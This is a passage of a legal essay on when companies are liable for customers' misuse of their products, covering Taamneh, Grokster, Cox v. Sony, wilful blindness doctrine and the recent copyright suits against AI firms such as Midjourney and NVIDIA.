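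This is odd as reasoning about evidence, because Lauria's indifference would have been the same state of mind whether his subscribers sold sex or heroin. A supplier who carries on despite a kidnapping may be more likely to want it, since he has ignored a much stronger reason to stop, but he may only be more callous or more frightened of the kidnappers. The judges' better argument was that people have a stronger duty to dissociate themselves from serious crimes than from petty ones. That justifies punishing someone who knowingly supplies a kidnapper without claiming that he wanted the kidnapping. It would also mean that the liability of a provider such as the image service could depend on how each state grades the customer's offence, so the same knowledge could incriminate the company in one state but not in another.

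### Advertising beside terrorist videos

In the later cases, victims and a foreign government sued for aiding and abetting. The Supreme Court made this hard to prove against a business that serves the general public, even though, unlike conspiracy, it requires no agreement with the wrongdoer.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, where a gunman killed 39 people on behalf of ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute covering anyone who aids and abets such an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, had recommended ISIS videos through their algorithms, and had earned money from advertisements shown beside those videos. The family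 conceded that the companies had tried to remove at least some ISIS accounts and posts.

All nine justices ruled for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas accepted that, on the facts alleged, the companies knew they were playing some role in what ISIS did, but he found no sign that they had consciously tried to help the attack succeed. He explained that courts weigh the amount of help against the helper's state of mind, so a remote or trivial contribution requires stronger proof of intent. The contribution here was remote because the family did not allege that ISIS used the platforms to plan the attack, or even that the gunman had used them.

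The Court described the advertising income when it set out the facts, but did not treat it as a sign that the companies wanted the attack. The companies also showed advertisements beside unrelated content, such as cookery videos, and their algorithms matched ISIS videos to likely viewers in the same way as any other content. They had given ISIS no "special treatment". Thomas called their relationship with it "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", like their relationship with most other users. Income that a company earns in the same way from all its users shows only the general profit motive, so it is not evidence that the company was more than indifferent to the misuse.

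The family could not connect the platforms to this attack in particular, so their argument would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere. Thomas did not rule out liability that broad, but he said it would require "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", meaning help so regular and deliberate that it amounts to taking part in each crime.

His model was *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 appeals court decision about a burglar's partner. Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch for five years while he went out most evenings and came home with antiques and jewellery. She kept the books for the sale of the stolen goods, had buyers make their cheques out to her and falsified her tax returns at his direction, and the couple became rich. Welch killed a man during a burglary, and the court held Hamilton liable for the death, although she was not there and may not have known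 about it. Welch could rely on her to turn the proceeds of every burglary into usable money. Her gain came from the burglaries, and her work had little point without them. ISIS could also rely on Facebook, but so could people who used it for lawful purposes.

One allegation against Google was stronger. Google shares some advertising revenue with people who post videos on YouTube, after reviewing and approving the videos. The family alleged that Google had approved ISIS videos and so had paid ISIS. Paying a wrongdoer is itself a form of help, unlike merely earning money from one, and if Google approved a video, somebody may have looked at it. The Court rejected the claim because the family had not alleged how much Google paid, how many accounts it approved or what the videos contained. Regular payments that an employee approved after watching an execution would be much stronger evidence of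 complicity than a few dollars paid after an automated check.

The same theory failed in the companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, brought by the family of an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks. The Ninth Circuit had held that Section 230 did not protect Google's revenue sharing, but that the family had not alleged enough to make Google liable for it. The family did not ask the Supreme Court to review the revenue-sharing part of the ruling. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the justices dealt with the case briefly, on the same ground as *Taamneh*, and so avoided the Section 230 question they had agreed to hear. Neither decision settles how much shared revenue would be enough for liability.

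### Guns and middlemen

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they aided dealers who unlawfully sold guns to traffickers for drug cartels. An American statute bars most suits against gun makers over crimes others commit with the makers' guns. Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly violate laws on selling or marketing guns, which can include aiding someone else's violation.

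The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces parts of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, in which she contrasted the case with *Direct Sales*. The morphine wholesaler in *Direct Sales* had courted one doctor whose orders had no plausible lawful purpose, whereas the gun makers knew only that some dealers at the end of their supply chain were breaking the law.

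Justice Sotomayor summarised the reasoning when she applied both decisions in the U.S. Supreme Court case Cox. According to her opinion, there was little doubt that some unlawful sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular criminal sale. Because it made a general accusation about an unstated number of dealers, it had to meet the demanding standard from Taamneh, "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". It could not do so because the manufacturers did not treat lawbreaking dealers differently from honest ones, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew, or could find out, which dealers supplied the cartels.

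It also helped the manufacturers that they sold to distributors, who then sold to dealers. The NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, emphasises this in *The Industry's Resounding Supreme Court Victory*, noting that the Court would not take the claim about "bad-apple dealers" at face value when the manufacturers supplied no dealers directly. A manufacturer earns the same on a gun whether a sports shooter or a cartel ends up with it, and may not know which when the gun has passed through two intermediaries. A lawyer on the industry's side told the ABA Journal that his client makes a legal product and is not responsible for criminals who misuse it.

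Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the main flaw was instead that Mexico had not tied its claims to violations of particular laws. She wrote that Mexico was attacking practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit," as Howe reported for SCOTUSblog. Her objection would remain even if the makers' accounts showed exactly how much they earned from the cartels.

### Is equal treatment a safe harbour?

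The main argument for these rulings is that without them, ordinary businesses would have a duty to police their customers. Thomas warned in Taamneh that merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods, and telephone companies for drug deals arranged over their lines. The scale of some services supports his warning when a provider would first have to find the wrongdoers. Users upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so viewing all of it once would require 30,000 people watching at all times.

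The argument is weaker when the provider already knows who the wrongdoer is. Lauria didn't need to monitor anyone's calls to learn about Terry, and a duty to stop serving her would have lost him one subscriber. But she presumably also used a telephone for things other than prostitution, and a business that must cut off customers it believes to be criminals will sometimes be wrong. The California judges worried about the disruption such "private officiousness" causes when the offence is minor. That concern is much weaker when the customer is making fake nude images of a classmate and the provider can refuse that one use without closing the account.

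The objection to the rulings is that they let a seller knowingly profit from crime without liability, as long as it treats all buyers alike. The image service could meet that condition simply by charging everyone 30 cents, whether abusive customers provide 4% of its income or 80%. Lauria's volume route would distinguish the two cases, because it counts a high share of unlawful business as evidence of intent. Taamneh and Smith & Wesson put more weight on what the defendant did for the wrongdoer, and the share of income played no part in either result.

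Direct Sales suggests that a provider could offer a feature to all its customers on identical terms and still show an intent to serve the abusive ones. The wholesaler printed its discounts and large lots in catalogues that went to doctors and druggists across the country, so most of what it offered Tate it offered to everyone. The letter with the red sticker was more personal, but the Court also condemned the general sales system, because such offers for morphine would appeal mainly to people selling it illegally. It is unclear whether a court would extend this reasoning to a product that no statute restricts. Like morphine, an undressing feature has a narrow lawful market, but the wholesaler also had evidence of this from the order forms and the Bureau's warnings.

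The emphasis on special treatment can also discourage partial efforts to prevent misuse. Meta charged suspected scammers more, which it says was meant to deter them, but a plaintiff can describe the higher price as a special arrangement with criminals. A company that never tried to identify scammers would not face that argument. Courts can avoid this result by asking whether the different treatment made the wrong easier or harder to commit. Thomas came close to asking this when he wrote that the companies had been passive, except perhaps in blocking some ISIS content.

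Taamneh's reach is uncertain. The case concerned a terrorism statute, and the Court decided it on the allegations alone. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* suggests that Justice Jackson wrote separately because she saw how broadly people could read the Court's opinion, which draws on general principles of tort and criminal law.

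Legislatures can impose duties that courts decline to create. The Lauria judges suggested licensing answering services and revoking the licences of those that tolerated prostitution, or making it a crime to supply such a service in aid of prostitution. California already punished people who rented out an apartment knowing that the tenant would use it for prostitution. Congress has since gone further, with a statute that covers people who knowingly benefit from sex trafficking.

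New York did something similar for guns in 2021, with a law that permits suits against manufacturers, wholesalers and dealers for endangering public safety through their sales. The industry's trade association challenged the law, arguing that federal law overrode it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge (Stemple, 2026, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Challenge to New York Law Allowing Suits Against Gun Industry*). The law stayed in force, but the justices did not rule on whether it is valid. A manufacturer that treats every buyer alike may therefore still have to defend its sales practices in New York.

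## Inducement in copyright law, from Grokster to Cox

Copyright law also protects most sellers who treat every buyer alike. A seller loses that protection by actively encouraging customers to infringe, which is called inducement. American courts have spent twenty years working out how far a seller's income can help prove inducement.

### The video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, which let viewers tape television programmes at home. As the U.S. Supreme Court recalled in *Cox*, a lower court held Sony liable after finding that infringement was the machine's major, or at least most conspicuous, use. The Court reversed that ruling 5–4 in *Sony v. Universal* (1984). It borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods with many uses, and held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial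 noninfringing uses."

Parcher, in *The Fact and Fiction of Grokster and Sony*, a comment in the UCLA Law Review, explains why the Betamax passed the Court's test. Most owners taped a programme to watch it once at a more convenient time, and the Court considered this fair use, which needs no permission. Some copyright owners didn't object to taping anyway. Sports leagues, for example, did not oppose recordings of their games, which made up 7.3% of use. The Court counted these recordings, together with those of religious and educational programmes, as a significant quantity.

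Sony made its money when it sold the recorder, so what an owner later taped didn't change how much Sony earned from him. A recorder that can copy films may sell better than one that can't, but seeking those extra sales is hard to separate from the general profit motive. The Court later remarked that nobody had shown that Sony took active steps to increase its profits from unlawful taping.

### The evidence against Grokster

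That remark comes from *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, and film studios and record companies sued them. The plaintiffs' statistician found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The defendants disputed the figure but conceded that most downloads infringed copyright. An appeals court had still ruled for the defendants because the software also had lawful uses.

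All nine justices disagreed with the appeals court. Justice David Souter wrote that *Sony* prevents courts from presuming intent merely because a company sells a product it knows some people will misuse, but does not require them to ignore other evidence of intent. A company that distributes a product to promote infringement, and shows that purpose by what it says or does, is liable for the infringement that follows.

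Souter began with the customers the two companies had pursued. Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, was losing a lawsuit to the record companies, and StreamCast expected Napster's users to need a replacement. An executive wrote that StreamCast would be "positioned to capture the flood of their 32 million users". StreamCast also drafted an advertisement about where users went "when the lights went off at Napster". Nobody established that the company had published it, but Souter thought a draft could reveal its purpose just as well. There was less evidence against Grokster, which had put codes in its website so that people searching for Napster would find it, and had sent users a newsletter promoting access to popular copyrighted music.

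He next considered what the companies had done to limit infringement. Neither had tried to build a filter, but he warned in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement is not enough by itself for liability if the product has substantial lawful uses. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that experts disagreed about whether a filter would work. StreamCast's other conduct is harder to excuse, because it turned down a company that offered to help it monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network.

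Souter last considered how the companies made money. Users paid nothing, and both companies sold advertising that appeared on the screen while the software was running. More use meant more advertisements and more income, and most of the use was infringing. Souter wrote that this evidence "alone would not justify an inference of unlawful intent," but that its meaning was clear in the context of the whole record.

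The limit makes sense, because the same is true of a newspaper's website. Taken alone, the fact has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The *Grokster* opinion does not explain as fully why the revenue model becomes useful evidence when combined with the other facts. One reason is that it rules out an innocent explanation for pursuing Napster's users. A shop selling licensed songs would also have wanted those customers, and Breyer noted that many people were already moving from services like Grokster to lawful shops that charged less than a dollar a song. But StreamCast had nothing to sell them, so it could profit only if they kept using its software, and it had good reason to expect them to use it as they had used Napster. Under Duff's test, infringement was a means to the income, and StreamCast's plan would have failed without it.

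The revenue model also supplies a reason for leaving out a filter, though a merely indifferent company would have had the same reason.

The justices overturned the judgment that had favoured the companies and sent the case back, without finding either company liable. Grokster settled and closed a few months later, and StreamCast lost in the trial court in 2006.

### LimeWire and isoHunt

Lower courts continued to treat revenue as supporting evidence. *Arista Records v. Lime Group* (2010) concerned LimeWire, a file-sharing program with free and paid versions. An expert for the record companies estimated that almost 99% of the files users asked to download were copyrighted or probably copyrighted. The company's annual revenue grew from nearly $6 million in 2004 to an estimated $20 million in 2006. Judge Kimba Wood, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, held that the company had induced infringement.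 One factor was that its business depended on infringing use. She also considered its efforts to attract former Napster users, its help to infringers and its failure to limit infringement.

LimeWire had built a filter that stopped users from sharing songs they had bought from its own online shop. This is better evidence than the growth in revenue, because it shows that the company could block some copying and did so when its own sales were at stake. It still leaves some doubt about purpose, since a company might protect the songs it sells and not care about anyone else's.

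In *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013), the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar ruling against Gary Fung, who ran isoHunt and other websites that helped people find films to download. Nearly all his income came from advertising, and the film studios' expert estimated that 90% to 96% of the material was infringing. But Fung had also run a feature called "Box Office Movies", which listed the highest-earning films then in American cinemas and invited users to upload the files needed to download them. The invitation plainly encouraged infringement, and the advertising income explained why Fung would want users to accept it.

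### Businesses that begin with infringement

In *Separating the Sony Sheep from the Grokster Goats* (2008), Columbia copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg reads *Grokster* to mean that courts will hold a company liable if its founders planned from the start to build the business on inducing infringement. Such a company differs from Sony, which would have had a business without the infringers because its recorders had a lawful market.

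This approach is attractive because a plan made before launch can't be a reaction to what customers later wanted. StreamCast's documents showed that its executives were counting on Napster's users before those users arrived. The approach is less helpful with a company that comes to depend on misuse only later, like the maker of the tool for illustrators, because its founding documents would look innocent.

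In his *Grokster* concurrence, Breyer had already given a reason to be wary of business plans as evidence. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Jane Ginsburg's mother, wanted stronger proof that file-sharing software had lawful uses. Breyer objected that if companies had to produce business plans and profit estimates to earn protection, inventors "in the garage, the dorm room" would face long and expensive trials. They would also have to guess how a judge might later weigh rough forecasts, and could lose a lot of money if they guessed wrong.

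Breyer accepted liability for companies that actively induce infringement, including those like StreamCast. His objection applies to the many companies whose founders wrote something careless about growth. Parcher thought *Grokster* had left its rule too unclear for these companies to predict their liability, and advised them to compare their conduct with the facts of the case.

### Cox and its paying subscribers

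Sony was on the other side in *Cox v. Sony*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 25 March 2026. Sony Music and other music companies had hired MarkMonitor, a firm whose software traces illegal copying to particular internet connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent 163,148 notices to Cox, an internet provider with around six million subscribers. Cox said it warned a subscriber after the second notice, suspended the connection after further ones, and could end the service after 13.

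During that period Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited remarks by Cox employees who resented the notices and were unwilling to act on them because they wanted to protect subscription revenue. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the identified infringement.

The comparison with non-payers does little to show that Cox meant to promote piracy, because an internet provider that was merely indifferent to it would have produced much the same figures. Cox lost little by disconnecting a subscriber who had stopped paying, whereas terminating an infringer meant losing a paying customer. The figures do show that Cox could disconnect people when it had a financial reason to.

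The staff remarks have a similar weakness. They suggest that Cox wanted to keep subscribers who infringed, not that it wanted them to infringe. Cox charged a flat monthly fee, so it made money from piracy only when people paid for a connection, or a faster one, because of it.

Cox's 98% figure is also hard to assess. It covers only detected infringement, so a subscriber who learned to hide his copying might look the same as one who stopped.

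Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a copyright owner can prove the intent needed for contributory liability only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement through specific acts or sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony lost on both because Cox had discouraged infringement with warnings and suspensions, and the internet has many lawful uses. Thomas therefore did not need to decide whose figures were more revealing. He mentioned the staff remarks when he described the dispute but did not return to them.

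Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, also ruled for Cox, but she thought common-law aiding and abetting should have remained available as a third basis for liability. She thought Sony would have failed on that basis too, because a notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer might be anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet companies with thousands of subscribers of their own. She concluded that Sony had shown, at most, that Cox was indifferent to infringement.

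She was more worried about what the majority's rule would permit in future. Suppose a man asks a new provider for an internet connection because his previous provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, the new provider can sell him one without risking liability. His entire fee would be revenue from misuse, since he became a customer only because of his piracy, and the provider would know this.

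Congress had tried to give providers a reason to act in such cases. A 1998 statute shields them from some copyright claims if they have a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Sotomayor objected that providers would no longer need the shield and could stop enforcing such policies. Thomas replied that the statute creates defences and does not make anyone liable.

### What revenue evidence can still do

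The two *Cox* opinions describe *Grokster* differently. Sotomayor lists the revenue model among the ways the software companies encouraged infringement, along with their pursuit of earlier services' users and their lack of filters. Thomas says the "principal object" of the companies' business models was the downloading of copyrighted works.

In assessing Cox, however, Thomas asked only whether Sony had evidence of "express promotion, marketing, and intent to promote" infringement. He took those words from the first half of a sentence in *Grokster*; in the second half, Souter wrote that the companies' business models confirmed their object. Thomas did not consider whether Cox's business model was evidence of intent, perhaps because a flat monthly fee would be such weak evidence. A plaintiff could therefore still argue that revenue counts when it helps explain why a provider engaged in some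 promotion.

In an inducement claim, a copyright owner can now probably use a provider's revenue only to help interpret ambiguous conduct, such as an advertisement. Earning money is not a specific act of encouragement, so a complaint that describes only a provider's income should fail. But suppose a company publishes a picture of a famous cartoon character as a sample of what its software can draw. The company may be inviting users to make copies, or just showing off its drawing quality. An invitation is more likely if internal records show that such characters bring in most new subscribers and that the marketing staff knew it.

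Revenue could also matter on the tailored-service route, because a lawful use can count if it is "commercially significant". Revenue figures will usually help the provider here. An image company that earns 96% of its income from book covers and product shots plainly has such a use. A company that earns only 2% from lawful uses is in a worse position, but the *Sony* test depends on what a product is capable of, and Breyer took this to include lawful uses that are likely to develop later. The Court declined in *Grokster* to say how large the lawful share must be, and it did not set a figure in *Cox*.

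Revenue evidence has lost the most value where it is used to prove knowledge. A monthly report showing managers where the money came from used to help establish contributory infringement in courts that asked whether the provider knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. After *Cox*, even a detailed report of this kind is not enough to establish liability.

### The first cases against AI companies

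The New York Times and the Daily News sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming in part that the companies materially contributed to infringement by users of OpenAI's language models. After *Cox*, the newspapers agreed to drop these claims for good, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*. They then asked to add new theories of contributory liability against Microsoft, but the judge found no good cause for the late change. He therefore did not decide whether OpenAI or Microsoft had induced anyone to infringe.

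Authors suing the chipmaker NVIDIA did better because they could point to something specific it had supplied. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) describes their allegation that NVIDIA gave customers scripts, or short programs, for downloading and preparing The Pile, a collection of text for training language models. The Pile included about 196,640 books, which the authors say came from pirate libraries. NVIDIA (2026) answered that the scripts were part of a general-purpose AI development platform with substantial lawful uses, and that the authors had alleged no advertising or other encouragement.

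In May 2026 the judge let the contributory claim continue on both routes that *Cox* allows. He held that advertising is only one example of inducement and supplying code to fetch the copyrighted files could be another. For the tailored-service route, he considered the scripts rather than the whole platform, and the authors who sued alleged that the scripts did nothing except speed up infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, stresses that they have yet to prove these allegations.

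If other judges examine features separately, as the court did with the scripts, a company that charges for particular features could not defend one built for misuse by pointing to lawful income from everything else it sells, because only the revenue from that feature would be relevant.

NVIDIA's income came up only in the authors' vicarious claim, not in the contributory ruling. The judge dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the authors to try again. Loeb & Loeb report that the authors had not shown that NVIDIA could control what its customers did, or that access to The Pile was a "draw" for customers.

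A ruling against Twitter, now X, suggests that some judges may read *Cox* narrowly. The photographer Michael Grecco alleged that he sent takedown notices for 111 works and Twitter ignored them. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let his contributory claim continue because Twitter knew about the infringement and could have removed the pictures. She rejected inducement, reasoning that failing to remove something does not show an aim of promoting it. In a footnote, she distinguished *Cox* because Twitter had received detailed notices and done nothing.

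Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, finds the footnote unconvincing because Cox had also received a great many notices. He suspects that the judge had written most of her opinion before the Supreme Court ruled. Frankfurt Kurnit defends the footnote better, arguing that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. But Thomas wrote that knowledge with insufficient action is not enough, and doing nothing seems to be the extreme case of insufficient action. Grecco's allegation that the pictures increased Twitter's traffic and revenue helped only his vicarious claim.

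### Midjourney's $300 million

Disney and Universal, the companies that sued Sony over the Betamax, are now suing Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to an AI image generator. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) alleges that Midjourney "made $300 million last year alone" and has attracted millions of subscribers through a "bootlegging business model". The studios say that subscribers who ask for Darth Vader or the Minions receive a high-quality picture of the characters, and that Midjourney ignored the studios' requests to stop because it was focused on "its own bottom line".

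The $300 million is mainly evidence that Midjourney is a successful business, because it covers every subscriber, including people who have never asked for a film character. To estimate the revenue from misuse, the studios would need to know how many customers would leave if Midjourney refused to draw such characters.

Other allegations are closer to the evidence in *Grokster* and *Lime Group*. The studios say Midjourney uses their characters in its own marketing. They also say that it already blocks some violent and nude images, and that other AI companies have measures to stop users from copying protected characters. If that is right, Midjourney will find it hard to argue that filtering is impossible, although under *Grokster* a court cannot infer intent from the missing filter alone.

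In July 2026 Midjourney, relying on *Cox*, asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim without a trial (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). Midjourney denies that it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios replied that *Cox* does not protect companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). In its last brief, Midjourney said that the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and on the conduct of third parties (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

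In May 2026 another federal judge refused to dismiss the studios' similar claims against MiniMax, the company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that MiniMax allegedly advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", using generated images of the studios' superheroes, and paid Instagram users to promote it in the same way. The judge considered this enough to allege inducement. If Kronstadt agrees, Midjourney's use of the characters in its marketing will matter more than its $300 million.

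No report of a decision on Midjourney's motion had appeared by early December 2026. In late September, a magistrate judge approved arrangements for Midjourney to hand over its training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The studios' claim that Midjourney itself copied their work would continue even if the motion were granted, so the approval doesn't indicate how the court will rule. According to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026), the studios say the motion also doesn't address their vicarious claim, which requires proof that Midjourney profited directly from the infringement.

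## Wilful blindness and the decision not to measure misuse

After *Cox*, a copyright owner gains little by proving that a provider knew about infringement. The defendant's knowledge still matters in patent law, trademark law and many criminal statutes, so a provider that profits from misuse has a reason not to find out about it. Judges have responded with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

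### The copied fryer

SEB, a French maker of home appliances, invented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool, and obtained an American patent on it in 1991. In 1997 an American competitor, Sunbeam, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for sale outside the United States, so it carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it could legally sell its design, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He missed the patent and reported that the design infringed none of those he had found. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam the same month.

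In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered SEB's claim that Pentalpha had induced Sunbeam and other retailers to infringe its patent. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told Pentalpha that SEB had sued Sunbeam. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight justices, held that a company induces patent infringement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe a patent. He accepted wilful blindness in place of that knowledge if the defendant personally believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact."

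Alito found evidence of both. Pentalpha had researched the market, where sales of SEB's fryer were growing, and thought the technology valuable enough to copy. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many American patents. He knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack American patent markings, yet the company copied an overseas model. Sham's silence towards the lawyer was the most telling evidence. Alito could think of no motive for it except to prepare "a claim of plausible deniability". When asked whether the lawyer would have done better with the full facts, Sham replied only that a patent search isn't an easy job.

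The appeals court had also ruled against Pentalpha, but because the company had deliberately disregarded a known risk. Alito thought this standard too low, because a known risk can be much less than a high probability and because a person can be indifferent to a risk without trying to stay ignorant of it. Sham would have been merely reckless if he had recognised a substantial risk of infringement and gone ahead without checking, and merely negligent if the possibility had never occurred to him.

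Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting alone, wrote that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not broaden a statute by analogy. The traditional defence of the doctrine is that people who avoid the truth are as blameworthy as those who know it. That defence concerns blame, so it doesn't fully answer Kennedy's objection about what the statute covers.

### Where income enters

A provider that earns money from misuse has a motive for not looking, but the motive alone satisfies neither of Alito's conditions. If the provider has never suspected misuse, it lacks the belief, however strong its financial reason to remain ignorant. If it suspects the misuse, welcomes the money and carries on as before, it has done nothing to avoid learning more. The motive is most useful for interpreting an act that has more than one explanation, as Sham's silence might have had.

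A company may track its sales closely without measuring misuse. Suppose the image service's managers know that the "uncensored" setting earned $60,000 last month, which advertisements brought in the buyers and how long they remained customers, but have no figures on whose photographs the buyers uploaded. That gap is limited evidence of wilful blindness by itself, because a billing system produces sales figures automatically, while somebody has to design a count of abusive images. It would be much stronger evidence if an analyst had proposed such a count and a manager had stopped it to protect that income.

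### More than general knowledge

eBay, the online marketplace, earned fees on every sale, including sales of fakes. When the jeweller Tiffany sued it over counterfeit silver jewellery, an eBay manager estimated that completed listings with "Tiffany" in the title had brought in $4.1 million between April 2000 and June 2004. Tiffany had bought samples from the site and judged about three quarters to be fake. The trial judge thought its method flawed, so the share of the $4.1 million that came from fakes remained unclear.

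In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the Second Circuit ruled that eBay was not liable for contributory trademark infringement. The court applied the test from *Inwood*, a 1982 Supreme Court case, under which a company is liable if it keeps supplying "one whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. eBay knew in general that people were selling fakes, but the court required knowledge of particular listings. When Tiffany reported a listing, eBay removed it within 24 hours and refunded the fees it had charged.

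The court added that a company that suspects infringement may not avoid discovering particular cases "by looking the other way." eBay had not done so. It spent up to $20 million a year on safety, employed more than 200 people solely to combat infringement, and ran a filter with about 90 keywords for Tiffany goods. Its income from Tiffany listings, genuine and fake, averaged less than $1 million a year, which is small compared with the safety budget, although that budget covered the whole site.

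YouTube's own staff estimated that 75% to 80% of the videos it streamed contained copyrighted material, and a bank advising Google estimated that more than 60% of the site's content was "premium" copyrighted material, only a tenth of which was authorised. YouTube relied on the 1998 statute that shields websites from copyright claims over material their users upload, unless a site knows of infringing material and fails to remove it promptly. In *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc*, Judge José Cabranes (2012) held that these estimates were not enough on their own to show that YouTube knew of specific infringing clips.

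He sent the case back to the trial court partly because other documents concerned particular clips. The English Premier League and other rights owners argued that YouTube had searched for football videos to gauge their "value based on video usage" before a possible bid for broadcasting rights. A company may have to look at content to learn what it is worth, so its interest in revenue can lead it to knowledge it would prefer to avoid.

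Viacom, the media company that sued YouTube, also argued that not running a filter was wilful blindness. The advocacy group Public Knowledge explains that the judges rejected this argument because the statute says providers need not monitor their sites. Judge Cabranes held that wilful blindness could still apply to a provider that deliberately avoided confirming specific infringements. In 2013 the trial judge found that YouTube had neither specific knowledge nor wilful blindness, according to Midpage's *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube*.

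The landlords of an indoor mall in Georgia had a much weaker defence. Some of the mall's roughly 130 booths sold "Ray-Bans" for $15 or $20, when real ones cost $140 to $220. In one raid, about 30 officers spent more than 14 hours there and removed thousands of fakes in a tractor-trailer. When the property manager asked the tenants whether they sold counterfeits, all of them said no. The owners' daughter, who managed the wider shopping centre, admitted that she would expect guilty tenants to lie. On their lawyer's advice, the landlords decided to act against a tenant only if a court convicted him, and they renewed the leases of several tenants who had been arrested.

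Judge Jill Pryor (2019), in *Luxottica Group, S.p.A. v. Airport Mini Mall, LLC*, upheld a jury's award of $1.9 million to the owner of the Ray-Ban brand against the landlords of a mall where fakes were sold. She did not decide whether trademark law requires knowledge of specific infringements, because the landlords had enough reason to know of them even if it does. They could have found the fakes by walking around the mall, whereas eBay had about 100 million listings and never handled the goods.

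Pryor's version of wilful blindness is easier to prove than Alito's. She treated it as a form of having "reason to know" and described it as suspecting wrongdoing and deliberately failing to investigate. The landlords might have lost under Alito's test too, since they had decided not to act, but deciding to leave tenants alone is different from trying to stay ignorant of what they sell. Pryor did not use the rent the landlords collected as evidence of what they knew.

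### A service that keeps no logs

Suppose the image service keeps its bills but deletes every photograph, request and finished picture once the customer has downloaded the result. This prevents the company from learning which customers are abusive, the kind of specific knowledge that was missing in *Tiffany*. To prove wilful blindness under Alito's test, a victim would have to show that somebody in charge thought such abuse was highly probable and chose deletion to avoid confirming it.

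The timing of the decision matters a great deal. If the founders chose deletion before their first sale, the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1, because many honest companies would do the same. If a manager ordered deletion the week after two schools complained about pictures of their pupils, the ratio is much higher.

Privacy is the most natural innocent explanation for not measuring misuse. People upload pictures of themselves and their families, and an archive of intimate images would do great harm if it leaked. This explanation is less convincing if the company keeps the same photographs to train its next model. Privacy also doesn't explain why the company has no filter, because software can check a request and then delete it.

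Cost would also be a weak excuse for not keeping records. At one megabyte each, a month's million images would fill a terabyte, which a business with $300,000 in monthly sales can easily afford to store. Having people review every image would be expensive, but a random sample is enough to measure the problem. If 4% of the images are abusive, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 40, and the resulting estimate will usually fall between 3% and 5%. One employee could review the sample in a day. An internal message rejecting even this small check because of what it might reveal would be strong evidence of wilful blindness.

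Business customers may insist that their supplier keep none of their data. This is a good reason to delete their requests, but it doesn't justify deleting those of ordinary consumers. It is also a poor explanation if the company adopted the policy before any business customer asked for it. Promising "we keep no records" on the page that sells the company's undressing feature is worse, because the promise may encourage abusive customers to buy.

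### The incentive not to measure

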